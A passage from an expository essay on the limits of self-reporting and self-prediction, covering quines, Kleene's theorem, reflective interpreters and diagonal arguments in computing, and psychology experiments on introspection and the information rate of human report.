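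Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying it had always seemed "pretty obvious" that being part of the universe limits your predictions about it, and that Laplace would probably agree. Aaronson did grant that writing out the assumptions is often useful. The formal version makes it easier to see that the result has little to do with lost information. If a device answers no to "Is your answer no?", its answer is wrong, but anyone watching can see what it answered and work out that the correct reply was yes.

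The parity-bit machine shows that the two limits are independent. Its record identifies its whole state, so nothing goes unreported in Breuer's sense. Yet if a 1 in the first position means yes, the machine can't use that bit to correctly answer whether the bit itself is 0. Wolpert's theorem rules out a device that correctly answers every question, which is a much stronger requirement than reporting its state.

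### Observing whether an observation was correct

*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2005) reaches a conclusion close to Breuer's with an argument more like Wolpert's. Aerts calls an observer perfect for a property if it has a setting that gives the right answer whatever state the observed system is in. For every such setting, there must also be a reversed one that swaps yes and no. Aerts then asks whether an observer that is perfect for some yes-or-no property of itself can also perfectly observe that it is perfect. Applying the reversed setting to itself leads to a contradiction, because if the observer correctly reports that it is not perfect, the observation was perfect. Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

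Breuer's theorem shows that some states of a system look the same to an observer inside it, whereas Aerts identifies an observer's own accuracy as a property it can't observe perfectly. A second observer could check the first but would have the same problem with its own accuracy. Perfect observation requires the right answer in every state, including states the observer isn't in, and Aerts accepts that real observers can be right about many properties with high probability. An observer could report on itself accurately without being able to prove that the report was accurate.

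Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, adds the assumption that measuring a property always changes it. The argument starts with a list of all the measurements a system can make, each of which can be applied to any measurement on the list, including itself. It then defines a new measurement whose outcome, for each item on the list, is the disturbed version of what that item finds when applied to itself. Since a disturbed outcome always differs from the original, the new measurement differs from every item on the list in at least one case. It is therefore not on the list, so the system can't make it. This is an instance of a general theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere, which also applies to programs that try to predict themselves.

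The argument depends heavily on the disturbance. If measurement left even one outcome unchanged, the new measurement might agree with an old one. Svozil grants that in classical physics the disturbance can be as small as you like, as when a very light pendulum measures the swing of a very heavy one. In quantum physics the disturbance has a minimum, because the observer and the object must exchange at least one quantum of action. But copying out a program doesn't require a measurement that disturbs it, and Svozil also proves that a machine capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself.

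## Programs that know their own code

Svozil's proof concerns idealised machines, but people also write ordinary programs that contain complete descriptions of themselves. These programs came up in an argument on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. The post discusses how an artificial agent could connect its perceptions to a physical world that includes its own hardware. It imagines an agent, Cai, whose model of the world is a grid of nine tiles, with Cai itself as the black tile in the middle. According to a footnote, it is no surprise that the model leaves out Cai's inner workings, because an agent that represented itself in full would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on forever.

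One reader replied that this was obviously false, because an agent can use a quine to include an exact description of itself in its model. Another answered that a quine prints only its own source code, not the contents of the machine's registers and main memory or the voltages in its circuits.

The footnote's argument, like Hayek's regress of pictures within pictures, assumes that a description must work like a picture. But a program can use one piece of text for two purposes, which is how a quine avoids the regress.

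The second reader was right about quines, and what they leave out can matter. If a neural network misclassifies a photograph, the code for its artificial neurons and its learning rule won't explain the mistake without the weights, which training has left in memory. The first reader objected that you could criticise any self-description in this way, since there is always a lower physical level to describe, such as the quarks below the voltages. That objection is fair for exact voltages, which make no difference to a digital computer, but weak for registers and memory, which determine what the program does next and which a quine alone doesn't report.

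### How a quine works

Here is a quine in English:

> Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who obeys the instruction will write out the whole text, including the instruction. The result is the quoted sentence written twice, once without quotation marks and once with them.

A quine in the programming language Python uses the same trick:

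```python
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

It works in three steps:

1. The part before the second semicolon stores a template of 16 characters under the name `s`. The `%r` in the template marks a gap.
2. The expression `s%s` fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks. It also turns the double `%%` into a single `%`.
3. The `print` command outputs the result, which is the program's own 31 characters.

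The template describes everything in the program except its own contents, which the program supplies by copying the template into the gap. The template therefore never needs to contain a copy of itself.

Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "quine" in honour of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who worked on indirect self-reference (Tychonievich, 2012). Tychonievich adds that a program built this way can do more with its text than print it. For example, it could generate random programs and replace itself with any that did the same job faster, though there is no general method for telling whether two programs do the same job.

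A quine holds most of its text twice, once as instructions and once as data, so a self-printing version of a long program is about twice as long as the original. A program doesn't need this doubling if it can read the file it is stored in, as Olmo 3 could if someone gave it its file of weights.

The Python quine doesn't describe the Python interpreter, the far larger program that runs it. The quine's output is also the same on every run, so a reader can't learn from it what else was in the machine's memory.

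### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any mechanical procedure *f* that turns each program into a program, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*). If *f* turns each program *p* into a program that prints *p*, then *e* prints its own code, so it is a quine. More generally, if a program could do some task when given its own code, another program can do the equivalent task without being given its own code.

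Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives a short proof:

1. For any program *x*, let *q*(*x*) be the program that runs *x* on *x*'s own text, treats the result as a new program, and runs that on whatever input it has received. We can write *q*(*x*) down even if *x* turns out to run forever.
2. Let *b* be the program that takes any text *x* and outputs *f*(*q*(*x*)).
3. Let *e* be *q*(*b*). When *e* runs, it first runs *b* on *b*'s own text. The result is *f*(*q*(*b*)), which is *f*(*e*). It then runs *f*(*e*), so it behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does.

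The two programs behave alike, but their texts may differ. If we number all programs and let *f* add one to the number, then by the theorem at least two neighbouring programs in the list do the same thing.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies the theorem to AI agents. An agent's saved weights and the code that runs them form one finite string of bits, so the agent is a program in Kleene's sense, however large or capable it is. But the theorem guarantees only that some agents can use their own description. Whether a particular agent can depends on how people built it.

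### Inspecting a program while it runs

To report its memory, a program needs access to the state of its own execution. Reflective programming languages provide this access. Brian Cantwell Smith introduced them in a doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), with a version of Lisp called 3-Lisp.

Lisp programs run on an interpreter, a program that works through another program's text and carries it out. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) describes an interpreter that keeps track of three things. The *expression* is the piece of text it is working on, the *environment* lists the current value of each name, and the *continuation* is what remains to be done with the result. Suppose a program must print (x + 3) × 2, where x is 5. While the interpreter works on the part in brackets, the expression is "x + 3", the environment records that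 x is 5, and the continuation is to double the result and print it.

In 3-Lisp, a programmer can write a reflective procedure. When the program calls it, the interpreter passes it the expression, environment and continuation as ordinary data. The procedure can examine these and pass them back unchanged, and the program then prints 16. It can also change them first, for example by setting x to 10, in which case the program prints 26. Wand and Friedman mention programs that have to explain their behaviour to a user as one reason to want such a language.

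The three items are only part of the state. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) lists what the 3-Lisp interpreter leaves hidden: error handling, input and output, the set of data structures in memory, and the process that frees memory the program no longer needs. A designer could expose more of these.

The items also leave out the state of the reflective procedure that examines them. That procedure runs one level up, alongside the interpreter's own code, and has its own expression, environment and continuation. Another reflective procedure could inspect those, but it would run at the next level up and have its own state. In principle, a 3-Lisp program is therefore run by an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below it.

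This is the regress from the forum argument, but 3-Lisp runs on ordinary computers. Des Rivières calls a level "boring" if the interpreter there is only processing its own standard code. If a program inspects a finite number of levels, every level above some point is boring, and one conventional interpreter can replace all of them. In the simplest method, the computer starts with no extra levels and restarts the whole run with one more each time the program tries to inspect a level that isn't there.

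Since a finite machine can reproduce everything the tower does, the tower contains only a finite amount of information. But a program can't finish inspecting the levels one at a time, because each inspection produces a new state that it hasn't inspected. So Šekrst's regress applies to a system that reports each of its states through a further inspection. A system can avoid the regress by giving the reader enough information to calculate those states instead.

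### Replaying a run

Programmers already do this when they look for bugs, using a technique called deterministic record and replay. They record everything that enters a program from outside, such as keystrokes, network messages, clock readings and the order in which the processor switches between tasks. Programs usually get their "random" numbers from a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, so the programmers record that too. They can then rerun the code through exactly the same states and stop it wherever they like.

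The record can be tiny compared with the trace it regenerates. Suppose a program uses one megabyte of memory and runs for a billion steps. Writing out its memory after every step would take 10^15 bytes, or a thousand terabytes, while the code, input and seed might take a few thousand bytes.

Suppose a program prints its own code, as a quine does, followed by its input and its seed. Because the run is deterministic, a reader who runs the code with that input and seed also reproduces the states the program was in while it printed the report. The report therefore covers the reporting step, whereas in 3-Lisp the inspecting step was always left uninspected. There is no regress, but the program has to keep a copy of its input until the end, and the reader has to redo the computation. Breuer's theorem doesn't apply, because the only states that can occur are those that follow from some input and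 seed.

This report leaves out anything that affects the run without entering the record. For example, if a faulty memory chip flips a bit during the run, the replay will differ from the original. The report also doesn't explain the run. Someone who asks why a chess program gave up its queen could use the report to examine a billion states, but it wouldn't indicate which ones mattered.

### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

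Programs that can report everything they have done may still be unable to predict what they will do. Suppose someone writes a forecasting program, *F*. Given the code of any program that prints either "yes" or "no", *F* is supposed to work out which. By Kleene's theorem, we can write a contrary program, *D*, that does the following:

1. It obtains its own code.
2. It runs *F* on that code.
3. If *F* forecasts "yes", it prints "no". If *F* forecasts "no", it prints "yes".

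*F* either gives a wrong forecast for *D* or runs forever and gives none. Since *D* contains *F*, we can think of *F* as the part of *D* that tries to predict the whole. This is a diagonal argument, and Turing used one in 1936 to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will stop.

The argument rules out a forecaster that is right about every program, but a particular program can still predict itself. For example, it can print "I am about to print 7" and then print 7. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested a more drastic method, in which a program predicts that its entire memory will contain zeros and then deletes itself.

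Failing to predict an output is very different from failing to report a finished computation. Suppose *F* forecasts "yes" and *D* prints "no". *D* can also print its code and input, so that anyone can replay the run and see *F*'s calculation, the forecast and the reversal. *D* could falsify the forecast only because the forecast came before *D* had printed anything, and a report made afterwards can't change what happened.

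*F* had all of *D*'s code, so its failure, like that of Wolpert's devices, did not come from missing information. A second forecaster outside *D* could run *D* and see what it prints.

### Popper and Lloyd on predicting oneself

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine cannot fully predict its own future, even if it obeys the deterministic laws of classical physics. Takács, who calls the problem a paradox of predictability, says Popper derived this conclusion from Gödel's work. Gödel had constructed a statement that amounts to "this statement cannot be proved". A machine that makes predictions by proving them can run into a similar problem with a statement about what it will itself prove.

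Popper used the argument against determinism, and Takács goes further and calls scientific determinism self-contradictory. This follows only if determinism includes the claim that a predictor inside the world could foresee every event. The contrary program is deterministic, because its code determines what it will print, even though the forecast of its output is wrong.

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) argues more modestly that decision-makers can't in general know their decisions in advance, whether or not the world is deterministic, and that this explains why people feel that they have free will. Turing's proof allows programs unlimited time, which real decision-makers don't have, so Lloyd adds a deadline of *T* steps and counts a failure to answer by then as a "no".

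If a decision must be made within *T* steps, a forecaster can in principle predict it by running the decision-maker for *T* steps, but the forecaster can't always finish in time. Suppose some general method could forecast any such decision within *T* steps. A contrary decision-maker could apply the method to itself and do the opposite. Reversing the answer takes almost no time, so the decision-maker would also meet the deadline, and the forecast would be wrong. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision itself. Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

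*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) makes a similar point about any device with a fixed limit on its resources, provided that simulating a step takes more resources than performing it. Suppose a machine stops after 1,000 steps and needs two steps to simulate each one. It can simulate at most the first 500 steps of its own run. After the run, another machine with 2,000 steps available can reproduce all of it, so the limit on self-simulation is a limit on what the machine can do before its time runs out.

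Lloyd's slogan is too strong for particular cases, because the proof covers only methods that must work for every decision-maker. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time needs about a million additions, but a formula gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, in three operations. In Lloyd's own example, Lloyd would study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time and then always order the chile rellenos. Lloyd's wife could easily predict the order, presumably without simulating a brain.

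Lloyd's argument about decision-makers that question themselves doesn't require them to be very intelligent either. They must be able to carry out any computation, given enough memory, and to simulate themselves at least partly. A thermostat can't do this, but Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system could.

### Does every self-model have a blind spot?

In 1969 William Lawvere, whose theorem underlies Svozil's argument, found a general scheme for diagonal arguments. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (Yanofsky, 2003) uses this scheme to derive Cantor's theorem, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and several paradoxes. Higuchi explains the scheme with tables.

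A system might have three states and a self-model that answers a yes-or-no question about each state. The answers may depend on the system's current state, so the self-model has one row of answers for each state. We write 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Answers given in | About state A | About state B | About state C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

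The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains each state's answer about itself: 0, 1, 0. If we reverse each answer, we get 1, 0, 1. This can't be any of the rows, because it differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second, and from the third row in the third. We could add a fourth state to include this row, but the larger table would have a new diagonal and a new missing row.

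Lawvere's theorem generalises this. Let *E*(*a*, *x*) be the answer about *x* in row *a* of a table, and let *g* be any rule for changing answers. If the table contains every possible row, then some row *r* has the entry *g*(*E*(*x*, *x*)) for each *x*. Its entry for *r* itself gives *E*(*r*, *r*) = *g*(*E*(*r*, *r*)), so *g* leaves at least one answer unchanged. Swapping yes and no changes both answers, so no table of yes-or-no answers can contain every possible row.

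Nova Spivack's *Representational Incompleteness* presents a computer-checked theorem of this kind as proof that every self-model has a permanent blind spot. Spivack applies the theorem to brains, AI systems and organisations, and concludes that research into the inner workings of AI models can never produce a complete self-model.

The theorem is correct, but its standard of completeness is strange because it requires a self-model to have a row for every possible pattern of answers, including the false ones. An accurate self-model needs only the true pattern. Suppose the true answers for our three states are 1, 0, 1, and every row of the table gives exactly those answers. The diagonal is then 1, 0, 1, and flipping each answer gives 0, 1, 0. The theorem proves that this row is missing from the table, but this "blind spot" is wrong about every state.

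Checking the proof by computer doesn't help with this problem. As Higuchi explains, a machine-checked proof establishes a particular statement under particular assumptions, and anyone who applies it elsewhere has to show that the assumptions hold there. Spivack would still have to show that a full account of a system needs the missing row.

A table can contain its own reversed diagonal if some entries are allowed to be blank. Turing's universal machine can fill in a table with a row for every program and a column for every input, where each entry is the program's output on that input. One of the rows belongs to the program that looks up each diagonal entry and reverses it. To compute its own diagonal entry, that program first needs its own output, so it runs forever and the entry stays blank. The table still includes every program, but no program can determine in advance where all the blanks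 will be.

### A limit that depends on ability

None of these arguments needs a high level of ability as a premise. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a theorem that does. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
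- It is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem states that no system can have all three. In the simplest version of the proof, a system *A* judges whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs *A* on the program's own code. If *A* answers that the program always stops, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. The proof then goes as follows:

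1. If *A* answered that the program always stops, *A* would be wrong. An accurate *A* therefore never gives this answer.
2. Since *A* never gives this answer, the program always stops.
3. People who trust *A* can follow these two steps, so they can prove that the program stops. *A* can't give the correct answer, so *A* isn't human-level.

This version assumes that *A* always finishes and doesn't use chance. A more general version drops both assumptions. In it, the constructed program receives a supposed trace of *A*'s computation and checks that every step is valid. So the proof relies on *A* having a complete trace that another program can check.

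Retraining *A* to recognise the troublesome program doesn't avoid the result, because the retrained *A* is a new system, and the same method produces a new program on which it fails. Letting *A* give probabilities that may be wrong by up to 0.25 doesn't help either, provided *A* always finishes. Some program then stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but *A* can only output "don't know" for it. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program with a short proof that it will not stop within *T* steps, but *A* can't reach this conclusion without running for almost *T* steps itself.

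Ability matters here because a system that always says "don't know" is accurate, and people can safely trust it. A system has to give up accuracy or trust only if we also require it to match humans. But this requirement is severe, because a system that outperformed every mathematician on all other problems would still not count as human-level if it couldn't solve this one. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the theorem concerns the worst case, and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

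The humans succeed where *A* fails because they can assume that *A* is accurate without affecting what it does, not because they reason better. If *A* used the same assumption to conclude that the program stops, its answer would make the program run forever.

The theorem therefore has little bearing on whether capable systems can report their own computation. The question *A* can't answer requires predicting what a program containing *A* will do. *A* can still say "don't know" and then provide its code and a full trace of how it arrived at that answer.

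An accurate system may be unable to report that it is accurate. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) studies idealised machines that know whatever they can prove from their axioms, and constructs a truthful one that knows exactly which program it is but doesn't know that everything it knows is true. Timothy Carlson had already proved that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, without knowing which program.

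A truthful machine that knows its own code can't also know that it is truthful, so someone else would have to establish that. Suppose it knew both, and consider a program that searches through everything the machine will ever prove and stops only if it finds a proof that the program itself never stops. The machine could reason that if it ever proved this, the program would stop, and the machine would have proved something false. Since it knows that it proves only truths, it would conclude that the program never stops. But that conclusion is the proof the program is searching for, so the program would find it and stop, and the truthful machine would have proved something false.

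## People explaining their own choices

Although a computer program can contain its own code, people can't inspect the wiring of their own brains. They still explain their choices, usually without hesitation. Psychologists test these explanations by changing something that influences a choice and then asking people why they chose as they did.

### Stockings, cords and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known survey of this research and includes several of their own experiments. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices.

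In one experiment, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked them to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it was a reason when the interviewer suggested it.

The review also describes a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords moving. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Many said the idea had just dawned on them, and one psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Fewer than a third mentioned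 the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, and all of them credited that hint instead of the moving cord, though it had helped nobody.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible. If so, an outsider should give much the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a file about a woman applying for a job. Versions of the file differed in five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Nisbett and Bellows measured the details' actual influence by comparing ratings across versions. Observers who had never seen the file guessed the influence of each detail from a one-line description.

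The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual influence | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual influence. Both groups were wrong in similar ways about the other ratings. On this evidence, the readers had no privileged access to their own judgements, meaning they knew no more about them than an outsider could.

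The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because each correlation is calculated from only five details. The actual influence is also measured as a difference between groups, which a reader who has seen only one version of the file can't observe. Averaging the reports hides any reader who was right about their own unusual judgement. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that readers had some access to what influenced their judgements.

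Another of the experiments has a similar problem. In it, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. The pair "ocean" and "moon", for example, was meant to prompt the answer Tide. On average, such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Students explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. But about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it without the word pairs, so their explanations may have been right. The pairs presumably worked on the others only because they already knew the brand.

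The stocking shoppers may have been partly right too. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the shoppers were following a habit of shopping around and passing over early items in favour of later ones. A shopper who said they chose the last pair because it seemed softer could be right about that without knowing why it seemed softer.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some of these difficulties. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also granted that people might do better if someone interrupted them during a decision or coached them in introspection.

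### Explaining a choice they didn't make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. In three of each person's fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected instead.

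People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they readily explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. One person mentioned liking earrings, although the woman they had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. These explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

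The remark about earrings can't describe what led to the original choice. It is a confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation that doesn't match the process that produced the behaviour. The experiment shows that people can confabulate without any outward sign of it, but not how often they do when nobody is tricking them. Participants had no reason to suspect a card trick, so they may have looked at the face in front of them and described what was attractive about it. The choice also had no consequences, and they had seen the faces only briefly.

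In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer guided people through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. So they often had the information needed to spot a swap, but an ordinary "why?" didn't prompt them to use it. The result doesn't show that their reasons were correct, because people can remember a face without knowing what made it attractive.

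### When people report accurately

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that the quality of a report depends on what the researcher asks for. People can report information while they are attending to it, and for a short time afterwards. Ericsson and Simon therefore asked people to think aloud, saying whatever passed through their minds as they worked, without explaining it. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 might say "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two". From this, a researcher can learn a lot about the method, but not how the person remembered that six fours are twenty-four. Nisbett and Wilson likewise observe that people can give their mother's maiden name at once but can't say how they retrieved it.

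Researchers can check such reports by experiment. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon describe an undergraduate who practised until he could repeat back 79 random digits, up from seven. He was a keen runner and said he remembered groups of digits as race times. When the researchers gave him digits that couldn't be race times, his performance fell almost to its original level. His report had correctly identified a step his performance depended on.

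Talking might also change the thinking it describes, which would be a form of self-inclusion limit. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies comparing people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud slowed people down but barely affected their performance. Asking them to explain what they were doing improved their performance, so an explanation given during a task can describe a different process from the one people would have used in silence.

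People can report accurately on their choices, as well as on puzzles and memory tests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much weight they had given each attribute and said whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as basing their choice on one attribute alone. The researchers then calculated which weights and shortcuts best fitted the choices. For example, if someone nearly always chose the larger home regardless of its kitchen, size would get a large weight and the kitchen a small one.

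The correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of choices between homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher. People were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% were right about all three, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

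To test whether an outsider could do as well, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The people who made the choices therefore knew something the choices didn't reveal.

This is privileged access, but people may have it without observing their own decisions. Someone who has always hated traffic noise can report giving it a large weight without having observed any of the 100 decisions. Morris and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by checking whether observers did better when judging people demographically similar to themselves. They didn't, but people of the same age and background can have very different histories with traffic noise.

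The conditions were also unusually favourable. The relevant attributes were on the screen, and people made the same kind of choice 100 times after being told to pay attention to how they were choosing. The stocking shoppers made a single choice with no such instruction, under an influence that few people would think to mention. Together, the studies suggest that people can report the considerations they attend to much better than the influences they don't.

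Morris and colleagues also think that studies from the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's accuracy, because the researchers assumed that everyone combined all the attributes into an overall score. Only 40% of people in the new studies did so. The earlier researchers could therefore have marked someone wrong for correctly saying they had looked at one attribute and ignored the rest.

### Ten bits a second

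The limited capacity of speech did not cause the shoppers' mistake, since "because it was on the right" takes about a second to say. Even the nine weights in the home study, each on a 100-point scale, come to only about 60 bits (9 × log₂ 100). *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about ten bits of information per second, and at that rate a person could report the weights in about six seconds.

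The estimate is based on how many different outcomes a person could reliably produce in a given time. A skilled typist makes about ten keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. Memory contests give similar figures. The order of a shuffled pack of cards contains about 226 bits, and a record holder memorised the order of one pack in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Another champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about five bits per second. Some activities are faster, such as speech at 39 bits per second and reading at 28 to 45.

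The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. One light-detecting cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has six million of them, so the cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister put the ratio at about 100 million to one.

*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* puts conscious report at a few hundred bits per second, but much of the difference between estimates comes from how people count bits. One of its calculations gets about 190 bits per second for reading by counting eight bits per character. Counting one bit per character instead, because text is so predictable, reduces this to about 24.

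Critics mostly object to what the estimate leaves out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the estimate counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but says that including unconscious processes like walking could give much higher rates. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle, writing for a company that makes brain implants, describes a limit of 50 bits per second across many tasks.

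These objections matter less for self-reports than for behaviour in general. Adjusting your balance may take hundreds of bits, but you can't use those adjustments to tell anyone how you chose a film. The fairest figure for a spoken report is probably the rate of speech, 39 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about ten bits per second. If each of the brain's hundred billion neurons did so independently, reporting one second of their activity in speech would take about 800 years. Neurons share much of their information, so this is an overestimate, but a word-for-word report of the trace would clearly still take far too long. Any report that has to keep up with the brain faces this capacity limit, though the size of the gap depends on how compressible the brain's activity is.

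A report of the brain's wiring might be much shorter than a list of every connection. Zheng and Meister calculate that such a list would take up to 50 terabytes, which a person would need more than a million years to dictate at ten bits per second. They estimate that the information that shaped those connections comes to less than five gigabytes, with at most 0.8 gigabytes from the genome and less than four from a century of continuous learning at ten bits per second. Dictating all of that information would take about 120 years.

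As with a program's code and recorded inputs, a reader could in principle reconstruct the wiring from this information. In practice it wouldn't be enough, because chance also affects how a brain grows, and unconscious experience may leave traces that the estimate doesn't include. People also have no access to their own genome or to a complete record of what they have learned.

Zheng and Meister don't think conscious thought is much faster than speech. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which suggests that the mind takes in information about as fast as the hands can use it. They consider it an illusion that our inner life is far richer than anything we can express. They suggest that because we could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, it feels as though we are having them all at once. If they are right,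 speech can roughly keep up with conscious thought but falls far behind the processing that never becomes conscious.

### How a rich experience becomes a word

In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) take the feeling of richness more seriously, and argue that experiences seem too detailed to describe because the brain loses information at several stages before a person speaks.

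They measure the richness of a state *X* by its entropy, H(*X*), which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. If *Y* is a later state or a report, the loss is

H(*X*|*Y*) = H(*X*) − I(*X*;*Y*).

Here I(*X*;*Y*) is the information that *X* and *Y* share. The loss is the average number of questions about *X* that remain for someone who knows *Y*.

In their model, activity in working memory follows a path into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. Similarly, a marble dropped into an egg box rolls to the bottom of a cup wherever in that cup it lands. When people look at a line drawing of a cube that can be seen two ways, they see one version or the other, never a mixture. Once the pattern has settled, the brain turns it into words.

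Suppose there are sixteen equally likely paths and four attractors, with four paths leading to each. The speaker has only two words, and each word covers two attractors. The path contains four bits of information, the attractor two and the word one. After hearing the word, a listener who knows exactly how the speaker's brain works still needs three bits to identify the path.

The first loss is different from the limited speed of speech, because more words wouldn't recover a path that left no other record. They would only help the speaker say which attractor the activity reached. Ji and colleagues prove that attractors are less rich than the paths leading to them whenever several paths end in the same place. They don't measure the difference in a real brain, but they expect it to be large because a path involves billions of neurons, while working memory seems to hold only a handful of items.

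The model also assumes that only the settled pattern reaches the parts of the brain that produce speech. This follows global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes available across the brain only after the brain has amplified and sustained it for about a tenth of a second. If that is right, people can't report the path because of an access limit, since a brain with different wiring could keep a record of the path and send it to speech. The model would also explain why Maier's participants said the answer had just dawned on them, since the solution would have reached speech without the steps that produced it.

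The listener also affects what a report conveys. Ji and colleagues prove a result linking greater differences between two people's brains to greater loss when one describes an experience to the other. They measure this loss by the length of the shortest program that could reconstruct the speaker's experience from the listener's. If Bob thinks of Beethoven whenever Alice talks about tennis, an outsider who knows this could infer Alice's topic from Bob's thoughts, even though Bob's experience is nothing like Alice's.

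### Ability, skill and teaching

More intelligent people don't seem to report their choices more accurately. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people's accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, but neither a test of reasoning ability nor people's own ratings of their insight predicted it. Guided interviews helped people notice swapped photographs, so the right questions may matter more than general ability. But these studies covered narrow tasks, and ability could still matter for reports of more complicated reasoning.

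Skill can make reporting harder. As people practise, they attend to fewer of the steps, so thinking aloud reveals less. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described such skills with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists, for example, stay upright by turning slightly towards the side they are falling to, but many experienced cyclists couldn't tell you that.

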